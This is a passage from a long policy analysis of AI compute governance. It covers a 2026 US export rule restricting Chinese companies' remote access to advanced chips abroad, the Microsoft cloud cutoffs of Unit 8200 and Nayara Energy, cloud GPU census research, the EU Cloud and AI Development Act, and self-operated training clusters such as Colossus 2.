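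The rule is vague about the consequences of missing the deadline. Data centers that supply a "significant volume" of compute could face "future export restrictions". BIS does not define "significant volume", but it probably means the 12 million TPP. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the license would lift. If the chips arrived lawfully and the customer has not changed, it is hard to see what the operator is exporting or transferring. AnJie Broad nevertheless thinks BIS might treat continued service as an unauthorised change of use and respond by fining the operator, cutting its supplies or adding it to the Entity List.

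A company such as DayOne, which borrowed billions of dollars in October to expand in Johor, can hardly ignore a threat to its future chip supply. An operator with one finished cluster and no plans for another has less to lose, at least until its chips need replacing.

Chips already on a ship or plane on November 19 may still arrive under the old rules if they are delivered by December 21, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

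### What the seller has to ask

BIS expects a chip seller to obtain information about the know-your-customer checks of the foreign data center it sells to, and to be able to show BIS that information. The checks must cover whether people or companies in China and the other listed countries own or control any of the data center's customers, directly or indirectly. This ownership test is broader than the headquarters test for the license itself. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to prevent a Chinese company from escaping the rule through a restructuring or spin-off.

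If the data center refuses to answer, or cannot, the seller must presume that the data center intends to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. The seller then needs a license unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. A seller is therefore at risk if it doesn't ask, whereas under many rules that depend on what a company knows, not asking is safer.

Many data center operators will not know what a customer does with the machines or who its own customers are, because their contracts often give them no right to find out. HSF Kramer expects them to renegotiate some of these contracts. Katten advises them to get a statement from each customer of how it will use the compute, prohibit resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to inspect, suspend and terminate. If operators follow this advice, the rule will have given many of them a new contractual right to cut off a customer.

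The rule is the first to make customer checks a binding US requirement for a large part of the market for rented AI chips. Unlike the 2024 draft, it covers foreign data centers regardless of who owns them, including Oracle's site on Batam, because they all need chips from the same few suppliers. But it does not require anyone to report training runs, and a data center that serves only American or European developers mainly has to show that it has no large Chinese customers.

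### Recommender systems

Compute used only for a "commercial recommender system" does not require a license. The rule defines this as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. One example is the system that picks the next video on TikTok. A model that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify. The supplier has to send BIS a report that identifies the customer, states the amount of compute and describes the checks the supplier has made.

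ByteDance, probably DayOne's largest customer, could benefit greatly because it needs many chips to recommend videos. But it also develops some of China's most advanced generative models, and it can use the same chips for both. Recommender systems are neural networks that need training too, so a provider that knows a cluster is training a model would still have to find out what the model is for.

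Chris McGuire warned on the ChinaTalk podcast that a broad reading could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". BIS could narrow the loophole by asking for evidence that a cluster runs nothing else, such as logs from the customer's software, but the customer would have to cooperate.

The exception may also be less dependable than it looks. Katten noticed that the rule's introduction lets operators that serve recommender systems continue for only 90 days before they need a license, but the rule's text contains no such limit. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* thought officials had rushed the document, which seems to explain the contradiction.

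### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This requirement applies to any number of chips, regardless of who rents them or whether they are rented at all. For example, a Malaysian hospital that wants eight H100s for its own use now needs a license.

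Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each transaction. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents of these monthly reports, which include the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the number of chips and their TPP. The reports will give BIS a fairly detailed record of new American-owned AI capacity in the region, which it did not have before, but they will not identify who uses the chips. An American operator that rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company still needs a license under section 744.24.

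When BIS reviews applications for the five countries, it will consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with American investigators. It can add more countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips. Governments in the region therefore have a reason to police data centers themselves, even if they dislike the rule.

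### Whether BIS had the authority

The rule is hard to reconcile with BIS's long-standing advice to cloud companies that supplying computing capacity is not an export. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law. The law firm says it is unclear whether BIS has authority to impose every part of the rule without one.

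BIS can reply that it is regulating chips, not computing services. The law already lets it require an export license based on how the buyer will use the goods, and blocking chip shipments to a data center that will rent them to Alibaba is a fairly ordinary use of that power. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

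The argument is much weaker for chips that are already abroad. Even before this rule, the regulations defined an in-country transfer to include a change in how someone uses an item. But here the company keeps the chip in the same building and still runs customers' software on it, and only the customer changes. If that is a transfer of the chip, the old advice that renting out capacity is not an export hardly applies to advanced chips. A court would probably find it easier to uphold the controls on new shipments than the requirement that existing services stop after 90 days.

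Congress may settle the question before a court does, if it passes the remote-access provisions in the AI OVERWATCH Act, but a new law would not necessarily determine what the old law allowed in November 2026.

### The claim about the 2023 rule

BIS's 2023 rule required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. In the introduction to the new rule, BIS also wrote that this requirement had always covered chips for a data center whose "exclusive or primary" remote user was such a company, where "primary" means more than 50 percent of total compute. BIS said that companies that supplied chips for such data centers without a license should now report themselves.

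The claim has some basis in the wording, since "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity". If a data center orders a cluster because one Chinese customer has agreed to rent all of it, the chips are arguably for that customer. The sale of 32 racks to Indosat went through after the server maker had found INF Tech as a user. If INF Tech took more than half of the data center's compute, BIS could now argue that the sale needed a license.

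But hardly anyone seems to have read the rule that way at the time, and BIS did little to correct them. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that US law allowed rentals to Chinese companies, even in data centers inside the United States. BIS issued guidance that month confirming the 2023 requirement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) summarised the requirement as covering chips "destined for" Chinese companies and their subsidiaries, which does not clearly include chips that a Singaporean company buys and keeps. If majority rentals had needed a license since 2023, the gap that BIS asked Congress to close would have been much smaller than everyone involved described.

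Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments "contestable", but they seem weaker than that suggests. A company might well win in court by showing that it relied on BIS's published advice. It might still prefer to avoid a court case, since BIS decides on its future licenses. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer before making any self-disclosure.

The two tests cover different data centers. A data center with 400 H100s that rents 300 of them to a Chinese start-up is below the new threshold but above 50 percent, so under BIS's reading its supplier needed a license all along. One with 10,000 H100s that rents 2,000 to the same start-up is below 50 percent but above the new threshold.

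### Data centers in the United States

A Chinese company can still rent chips in a Virginia data center. Section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip in Virginia has not left the United States. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not reach such rentals. ChinaTalk predicts that BIS will clarify the point, but BIS probably cannot close the gap by rewording the rule, because the gap comes from the 2018 export act, which Congress would have to amend.

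This may matter less in practice. Analysts told The Straits Times that American hyperscalers were unlikely to risk serving Chinese companies, especially direct competitors. A smaller neocloud with unused capacity might be more willing. ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese laboratories will now rent in Virginia on a large scale.

Some officials might not mind, since American agencies can more easily monitor a customer renting computers in Virginia than one renting them in Johor. In one of the two scenarios in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Trump makes a deal with China that routes Chinese remote access through American hyperscalers. The rule as written would be compatible with that policy, whether or not anyone intended it.

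### Who will enforce it

BIS expects about 100 more license applications a year, which is manageable. The largest known Chinese rentals are at three sites in Johor, which a few inspectors could visit in a day. The rest of the market will be harder to check, because suppliers have to rely on what data centers tell them, and data centers have to rely on what their customers tell them.

Suppliers may turn out to be stricter than BIS. According to CNBC's reporting in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, Nvidia refuses to supply operators that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Its warnings concerned the pending bill, but its limit still matches the 50 percent in BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. It does not match the new license threshold. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's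 limit, yet exceed the license threshold more than six times over.

The government's willingness to enforce the rule is less certain than its ability to do so. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, so the officials who must apply the rule may be those who least wanted it.

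President Trump may not be keen on the rule either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 amid a scandal over diverted chips. ChinaTalk reported that Trump had successfully pressed the board to reinstate Huang a week after the rule came out, and said this left enforcement "up in the air".

The Commerce Department gave one early sign of firmness on November 23, when it put Megaspeed and six other companies and organisations in Southeast Asia on the Entity List. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had earlier paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and had held up the listing for months. The listing followed accusations about diversion, so it is weak evidence of how BIS will treat an operator that openly rents to ByteDance and keeps its chips in Malaysia. The license decisions due before February 17 will be the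 first real test.

BIS has not published any factors for those decisions. If it approves most applications, the rule will mainly produce a list of who rents what to whom, which would still be of some use. If it refuses most of them, China will lose roughly a fifth of its AI compute within a few months.

### Forecasts of the effect

ChinaTalk built a model to estimate how many months the rule could delay China in reaching a given amount of compute. If China would have reached that amount in March without the rule but reaches it in June instead, the delay is three months. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

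In the model, every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops delays China by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The share it stops depends on how much the rule legally covers, how many licenses BIS grants, and how much leaks through intermediaries. If the rule covers 95 percent of rented compute, BIS approves a fifth of that, and a quarter of the remainder leaks, the rule would stop 57 percent and delay China by about six months. With the same coverage, if BIS approves half and half of the rest leaks, it would stop about 24 percent and delay China by less than three months.

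According to ChinaTalk, the rule legally covers nearly all the large rentals that outsiders can see, so most of the uncertainty about its reach comes from approvals, leaks and the exception for recommender systems. Uncertainty about the rule's reach accounts for about half the spread in the model's results.

Six months less compute may set Chinese models back by less than six months, because Chinese developers can copy published methods, train their models on the answers of American ones, or steal the parameters of finished models. ChinaTalk expects the gap between models to be narrower than the gap in compute. Chinese developers would still need chips to serve those models to users.

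Rhodium Group compared two policies. Under the transactional policy, China keeps access to American compute through hyperscalers. Under the strict policy, the United States enforces the controls on remote access, stops smuggling and revokes the licenses for H200 sales to China. The table shows the projected ratio of US compute to Chinese firms' compute in 2030 under each policy.

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
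|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 17 | 5 |

Even if strict controls were the only reason Chinese chip production grew quickly, the United States would end up with five times as much compute as China, the same ratio as under the transactional policy with slow Chinese growth. This weakens the common objection that controls only push China to make its own chips. A stronger objection would concern the costs that the ratio leaves out, such as lost sales and Chinese retaliation.

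The strict scenario also combines three measures, so the rule on remote access accounts for only part of the difference. Together, the three measures would give the US a twelvefold advantage in 2027, compared with sixfold otherwise. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between the two policies is more likely than either.

Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to replace rented chips with their own designs, because it leaves foreign chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip made for a Chinese designer does not need a license. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. ChinaTalk does not include this effect in its model and expects BIS to approve most of the phone chips eventually.

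### Reactions in China

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18 that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He said it would probably affect the training schedule of Tencent's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The statement is fairly good evidence that rented chips mattered to Tencent's training plans, because the company was admitting a weakness to its shareholders, though companies have some reason to exaggerate the harm a foreign government does to them.

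Alibaba was more guarded than Tencent, warning on November 19 that the rule could affect some of its plans to build data centers abroad and saying it was still working out the consequences. It has more alternatives than Tencent, since it designs its own AI chips, and it spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) on equipment and buildings in the quarter to September, 60 percent more than a year earlier.

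Lau expected all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run and said the industry was progressing very fast. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, stressed how heavily these companies still depend on Nvidia's best chips. Both can be right, since they differ mostly on how many years the change will take.

The Chinese government called the rule "economic coercion" and promised to take "necessary steps" to protect its interests. BIS had announced the rule just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. A senior White House official reportedly said that export controls were not up for negotiation at the meeting. Leah Fahy of Capital Economics thought China might retaliate by tightening its own controls on critical minerals, which would virtually end the trade truce between the two countries.

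### Reactions in Southeast Asia

Singapore's government responded within hours, saying only that it was studying the details and talking to affected companies. It has to be careful because it is a center for both American and Chinese business and one of the five countries that now need licenses.

Most analysts The Straits Times consulted thought Malaysia would lose the most, because it had gained the most from the construction boom. Lim Siew Khee of the brokerage CGS International expected investment in AI to slow into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand, while companies waited to learn how BIS would handle licenses. Demand from local businesses and governments should keep some construction going, but that demand would have to grow quickly to fill the buildings that operators designed for ByteDance.

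Banks may feel the effects before the developers do. Dechert warned lenders that a data center might fail to get its chips, lose the customer whose rent was supposed to repay the loan, or be worth less as collateral. Katten advises them to check a borrower's customers before lending and to treat a breach of export rules as a default. A bank that follows this advice will want to know who is renting the chips throughout the life of the loan, and it can demand that information even from an operator that would ignore a letter from the US government.

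## Cloud providers and governments that cut off customers

Data center operators that fail to get a license under the November rule may have to stop serving their largest Chinese customers by February 17, 2027. Microsoft cut off two customers on a smaller scale in 2025. It stopped providing storage and AI services to an Israeli intelligence unit, and email and other office software to an Indian oil refiner. Neither case involved training a large AI model, but both show how a provider comes to withdraw service and what the customer can do about it.

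### Unit 8200's archive on Azure

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit had more intelligence on Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank than the army could store on its own servers. After a meeting in 2021, Microsoft engineers worked with the unit to let it use the company's cloud from inside its bases. The Guardian's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) reported that the archive of intercepted phone calls held up to 8,000 terabytes and was stored in a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands.

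The Guardian published its investigation on August 6, 2025. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants. The company's standard terms of service prohibit customers from using its cloud for mass surveillance of civilians.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees the outcome of the review on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). Microsoft had reviewed its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, without opening any of the Israeli defense ministry's files. It found evidence for parts of the reporting, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain ministry subscriptions and the storage and AI services that came with them, but continued its cybersecurity work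 for Israel.

SecurityWeek reported that the review had found that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. But Smith wrote only that the evidence supported "elements" of the reporting and that the review was still going on.

### What the business records could confirm

Microsoft could tell from its records that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands, but not that the files contained phone calls. Smith acknowledged that some of The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Once reporters made a specific accusation, the company could check it against its bills. Without that accusation, the bills would probably have looked like those of any large government customer.

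Similarly, if an insider accused a developer of training on dangerous data, the provider of the training cluster could confirm which chips the developer used and when, but not what data it trained on.

Some Microsoft employees may have known more than the bills showed. If +972 Magazine's sources are right, engineers had worked directly with the unit for years, much as Prime Intellect's staff worked with Arcee. But what engineers learn from customers does little to help a regulator unless the engineers have a duty to report it or feel safe doing so.

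### Fifty days

The archive had apparently left the Netherlands well before Microsoft acted. People familiar with the transfer told The Guardian that it happened in early August, within days of the investigation, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week requires a sustained rate of just over 100 gigabits per second. A provider that meters its traffic could hardly miss a transfer that large, but Microsoft had probably not begun its review by then.

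A developer could save its work much more quickly. Trinity Large's parameters take up 800 gigabytes, which the same connection could transfer in about a minute. The saved copy needed to restart a half-trained model is several times larger, but transferring it would still take only minutes.

A developer that was cut off could not take the chips along, though. Unit 8200 needed disk space, which any large cloud can supply, but a developer that lost 20,000 H100s in a market as tight as it was in spring 2026 might wait months for another cluster. Cutting off a customer should therefore hurt a training run much more than it hurt the Israeli archive, as long as the provider acts before the run is finished. Microsoft took 50 days after the newspaper article to cut off the unit, which is longer than the 33 days Arcee needed for its entire pre-training run.

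Microsoft presented the decision as its own, based on its terms of service. Lawfare pointed out that private companies may therefore hold "kill switches" over government surveillance programs. Microsoft was enforcing its own contract against a foreign state, whereas Heim and colleagues had imagined providers enforcing the law. Microsoft could do the same to an AI developer without new legislation, if the contract allowed it.

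### Sanctions on Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs a refinery in India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The European Union sanctioned it in July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost access to Outlook and Teams, and the company used Rediff, an Indian provider, for its communications in the meantime (Outlook Business, *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). Nayara complained that Microsoft was also blocking access to Nayara's own data and to software it had fully paid for (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025).

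Nayara sued for breach of contract. The Delhi High Court issued a notice on July 28, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. The court closed the case but let Nayara return to court if the problem recurred.

Losing email did less harm to the refinery than its other problems. It did cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

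Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to suspend its services. European law did not obviously bind an American company's dealings with a customer in India, but Microsoft has a large business in Europe and may not have wanted to risk violating it. Microsoft also has a large business in India, but the lawsuit probably explains why it restored services when it did. Microsoft never lost in court, and it said it was still discussing the matter with the European Union (Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025)).

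The same company took weeks to investigate one customer but only days to suspend another. With a sanctions list, a provider has a name and a date and only has to check whether the rule applies, whereas to enforce its terms of service it has to establish what the customer did. A government that wants to stop training runs quickly would do better to name the customer than to ask providers to judge the customer's conduct.

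Providers that cut customers off quickly will sometimes make mistakes. At Nebius' list price, ten idle days on 20,000 H100s would cost a developer about $22 million. A law that required providers to pause suspicious runs would have to specify who pays for the mistakes.

### Jurisdiction by location and by ownership

A government can claim authority over a data center because the data center is on its territory or because a company from its country runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls these the principles of territoriality and nationality. It cautions that actual control also depends on the government's power to enforce its legal claim, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the countries involved.

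Several governments had some claim over Unit 8200's archive, because the servers were in the Netherlands, Microsoft is American, and its European headquarters are in Ireland. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties later filed a data protection complaint in Ireland, alleging that Microsoft's handling of the data had facilitated war crimes (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*). Data protection law suited a complaint about recorded phone calls, but it would be much less useful against a developer training a dangerous model on public text.

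The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever they store it. People often cite the act as proof that the US government controls American clouds abroad, but a demand for data does not cut off a customer's service. To make Amazon cut off a customer in Frankfurt, the government would more likely use sanctions or export controls.

### A census of cloud GPUs

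Authority based on location gives little control to a country with no suitable chips on its territory. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, published by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in 2024, was the first attempt to map where cloud GPUs are. It covered six providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Each divides its network into regions, or groups of linked data centers near a particular city, and customers have to choose one. In October 2023, the researchers used the providers' websites and customer menus to record which of five Nvidia chips each region offered. They also interviewed ten experts.

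They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. They sorted countries by their best chip, treating the A100 and H100 as suitable for training and the older V100 as suitable mainly for running finished models.

| Group | Best chip on offer | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100 | 17 | United States, China, Japan, France, India |
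| Compute South | V100 | 13 | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa, Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | none | all others | Norway, Poland, the Philippines, most of Africa |

China had 27 of the 101 GPU regions and the United States had 22, but none of China's offered H100s. Only nine regions in the world did, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports the same data and finds that 13 OECD member countries could host training.

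China lacked H100s because of US export controls, but those controls don't explain why Brazil lacked them too. One expert told the researchers that very few customers do groundbreaking development, so a provider gains more from a few very large clusters than from many small ones. Developers in other countries can send their training work to the United States with little loss of speed. Providers put chips for running finished models closer to users because applications such as voice assistants have to answer quickly.

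Lehdonvirta and colleagues argued that a Compute North country could require audits of a developer's data and algorithms before training begins, while a Compute South country could at most control which models run locally. They are right about training runs inside the Compute North country's borders, but a developer that objects to the audit can choose one of the same cloud provider's regions in another country.

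### The limits of counting regions

The census counted a region with a few H100s the same as one with twenty thousand. Providers treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential, and none of the experts would or could supply figures. The experts generally agreed that American regions had more of each type of chip, so a count of chips would probably have shown an even larger American lead. The census also left out Google's own TPU chips, smaller cloud providers and private clusters.

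Parts of the census soon went out of date. In October 2023, Malaysia had only one GPU region, with V100s. Three years later, the sites in Johor were among the largest that Chinese developers rented anywhere. A new census of the same six providers could still miss those sites, because DayOne and Bridge are not among the six. The census listed Norway as having no cloud GPUs, but ByteDance has a cluster of Nvidia chips there. Norway has since required data center operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capacity and workloads, which would answer many of the questions that the researchers could not.

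Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu later extended their work in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), adding three European providers for a total of nine, with about 70 percent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, these providers had 225 regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries could host training. The European Union had 27 AI regions, one more than the United States, but European regions may be much smaller, which could explain why the European Commission considers Europe badly short of computing capacity.

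### Ownership of data centers and chips

Hawkins and colleagues asked how much AI compute each country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips. These are often different countries. For example, a data center in Frankfurt might belong to Amazon and run on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made in Taiwan.

If a country needs both local data centers and local owners to count as sovereign, only the United States, China and a few European countries qualify. That result partly reflects the choice of nine providers from the United States, China and Europe, which left out cloud companies from countries such as India and Brazil.

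Richardson and colleagues searched public sources on 193 countries up to the third quarter of 2024 and found 775 existing or planned data center projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share by value was 56 percent. Companies from the host country operated projects worth only 11 percent of the total value.

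The researchers also cite an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. If American companies operate 48 percent of the rest, the US government has some legal authority, through location or ownership, over about three-quarters of the world's capacity. That figure is probably too high, because the sources have little information on Chinese data centers, nearly all of which Chinese companies presumably run. The list of American operators also includes Equinix, which mostly rents space to tenants with their own machines. But more than a third of the total value had no identifiable operator, and some of that may be American too.

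Even a much lower figure would let the US government reach chips installed abroad years ago, which export controls can't easily affect. This worries other governments, because a country can pay for a data center at home and still have a foreign company running it.

### Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act

European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. Three American companies have more than 70 percent of the market. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (proposed June 3, 2026) gives these figures and lists as one risk that decisions made in another country could disrupt services in Europe. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits, and to steer public bodies toward clouds that foreign governments cannot easily interfere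 with.

For the second aim it proposes four levels of assurance, which Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes:

| Level | Main requirements | Providers under foreign control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Allowed, if no foreign government can make them report unexploited software flaws |
| 2 | All staff and equipment for the service in the EU, and a security certificate | Allowed, with safeguards against interruption, foreign access to data and foreign sanctions |
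| 3 | EU ownership and control | Allowed only from countries that the Commission has recognized |
| 4 | Higher-grade certificate and control over all software | Not allowed |

Nearly every cloud provider that sells to the public sector would have to meet level 1. National governments would assess which activities need a higher level, for example in health care, energy or defense. The Commission expects only about 1 percent of public services to need level 4, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

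Level 2 is the hardest to judge for American providers. An American company cannot promise to ignore US sanctions, so it would have to set up a European operation that could keep running if the parent company had to withdraw. Level 3 would be even harder to meet. A country is recognized only if it cannot compel its cloud companies to degrade or disrupt their service, and the United States can do so through sanctions.

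The European Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on the Cloud and AI Development Act on November 11, 2026. One of them, Reinier van Lanschot, warned that Europe's critical systems run on foreign technology and "someone else can switch it off", as Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports. The negotiators want accredited auditors to apply the levels the same way in every country, so that a provider cannot choose the most lenient one. They also want the act to help European technology companies compete abroad, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). The full Parliament should vote in April 2027, and the EU aims to adopt the law late that year.

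### Whether sovereign capacity is worth the cost

Nayara's experience supports the European argument for local capacity, although in its case the sanctions came from Europe. A company that had paid its bills lost access to its own data because of a decision made on another continent. A hospital or power grid in the same position could not wait for a court to rule. Local capacity would also help European companies that need to process data close to their users or are not allowed to send it abroad.

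The usual objection to sovereign controls is their economic cost. Whyman (2025), in *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum*, argued that they make economies less competitive by raising prices, slowing growth and reducing innovation. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warned that public bodies may also end up with certified providers that cannot handle serious AI work. The damage should be modest if only 1 percent of services need the strictest level, but level 3 could cover many more.

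ICLE, an American think tank, would rather have Europe build more data centers, with quicker permits and a better power grid, than exclude providers by nationality. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries map their dependencies and spread them over several suppliers and allies. Spreading dependencies is sensible advice for a public office that needs email and storage, but it is harder for an AI developer to follow, because few companies can supply a cluster large enough to train a leading model, and most of them are American.

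Others think the proposal does too little. Irion and Warso (2026) concluded in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that it was more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives. A preference for European technology would count for at most 15 of 120 points in a public tender. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* noted that public bodies could also keep an American provider if the alternatives were disproportionately expensive. American companies already sell "sovereign" versions of their clouds, but these often change the form of a customer's dependence on them instead of ending it, according to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*.

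The assurance levels would have little effect on AI training because they govern what public bodies buy. A private developer in Paris could keep training its models on Amazon's machines. The Commission could later extend the risk assessments to private companies in essential sectors such as energy and transport. Most AI developers rent their computers, so the planned extra data center capacity would probably matter more to them than the assurance levels.

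A European developer in a European-owned data center would still depend on American chips. The US government could not switch those chips off, but it could refuse to license replacements. As Inside Global Tech describes them, none of the four levels requires European chips. The proposal encourages their use only through the 15 points in public tenders.

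## Large training runs outside the commercial cloud

Cloud providers can check a developer as a customer only if it rents its computers from another company. Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly train on machines they run themselves. Volunteers have trained smaller models on computers connected over the internet. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model in China on Huawei chips, which no American rule on remote access covers.

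### Colossus 2

SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the largest clusters an AI developer has built for itself. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), by June 2026 the cluster had about 440,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, with as much computing power as 1.1 million H100s. Its computers can draw 946 megawatts, and the site cost about $35.8 billion. If all the chips worked on one training run at 40 percent of full speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in under three days.

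SpaceX's AI company, xAI, began clearing land for a cluster at the end of February 2025 and had the first 110,000 chips running by October. Epoch AI worked this out from satellite and drone images, the size of the cooling equipment and SpaceX's filings. Outsiders can therefore find and measure such a cluster without any provider's records, but they cannot see what is being trained on it.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 second as of November, behind the 1,037-megawatt campus in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic and ahead of OpenAI's 824-megawatt site in Abilene. The true order may differ, because about a fifth of these estimates are probably wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Anthropic and OpenAI both rent their sites, so a rule for cloud providers would cover two of the three largest AI data centers, but only part of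 Colossus 2.

It would cover part of Colossus 2 because SpaceX shares the site with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes AI coding software. SpaceX got 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue from one customer, reportedly Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX raised US$40 billion in debt deal, predicts neocloud shakeout* puts total revenue for the quarter at $14.58 billion, including $7.56 billion from AI. Anthropic therefore probably supplied about two-thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* (2026) reported that Google also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips.

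If the law required customer checks, SpaceX would have to ask Anthropic and Google what they were doing with its machines. The checks would not cover SpaceX's training of its own model, Grok, because that involves no customer.

### Who owns the chips on paper

SpaceX is financing its next chips through a deal that will formally make it a renter. UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026) describes a $44 billion package in which a trust sells debt to investors and passes the money to a separate legal entity, which will buy Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and lease them to SpaceX. The debt probably will not appear on SpaceX's balance sheet. According to Mint's *Elon Musk says SpaceX closed $40 billion debt deal for AI chips*, an earlier arrangement of this kind went wrong, and SpaceX had to record about $13 billion of the debt as its own.

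SpaceX will run the new chips, so the entity that owns them will not function as a cloud provider. Its investors mainly need to know whether SpaceX can pay. They could write conditions on training into the lease, but they would have no usage records to check whether SpaceX was meeting them. A rule meant to put an independent company between developers and chips would have to depend on who operates the machines, because legal ownership can be little more than a way to borrow money.

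Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips that partners host. Whether anyone outside Anthropic can count the chip-hours or cut the power depends on how much of the operation those partners run.

### How much frontier compute developers rent

Google owns far more AI compute than SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's total at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's AI compute. Most of it is TPUs, which Google designs itself. But Google also uses its chips for search and advertising and rents many of them out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used a little under half of Google's chips in operation at the end of 2025. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and its laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, used roughly half of those in operation.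 Meta used much of the rest to select posts and advertisements for its users.

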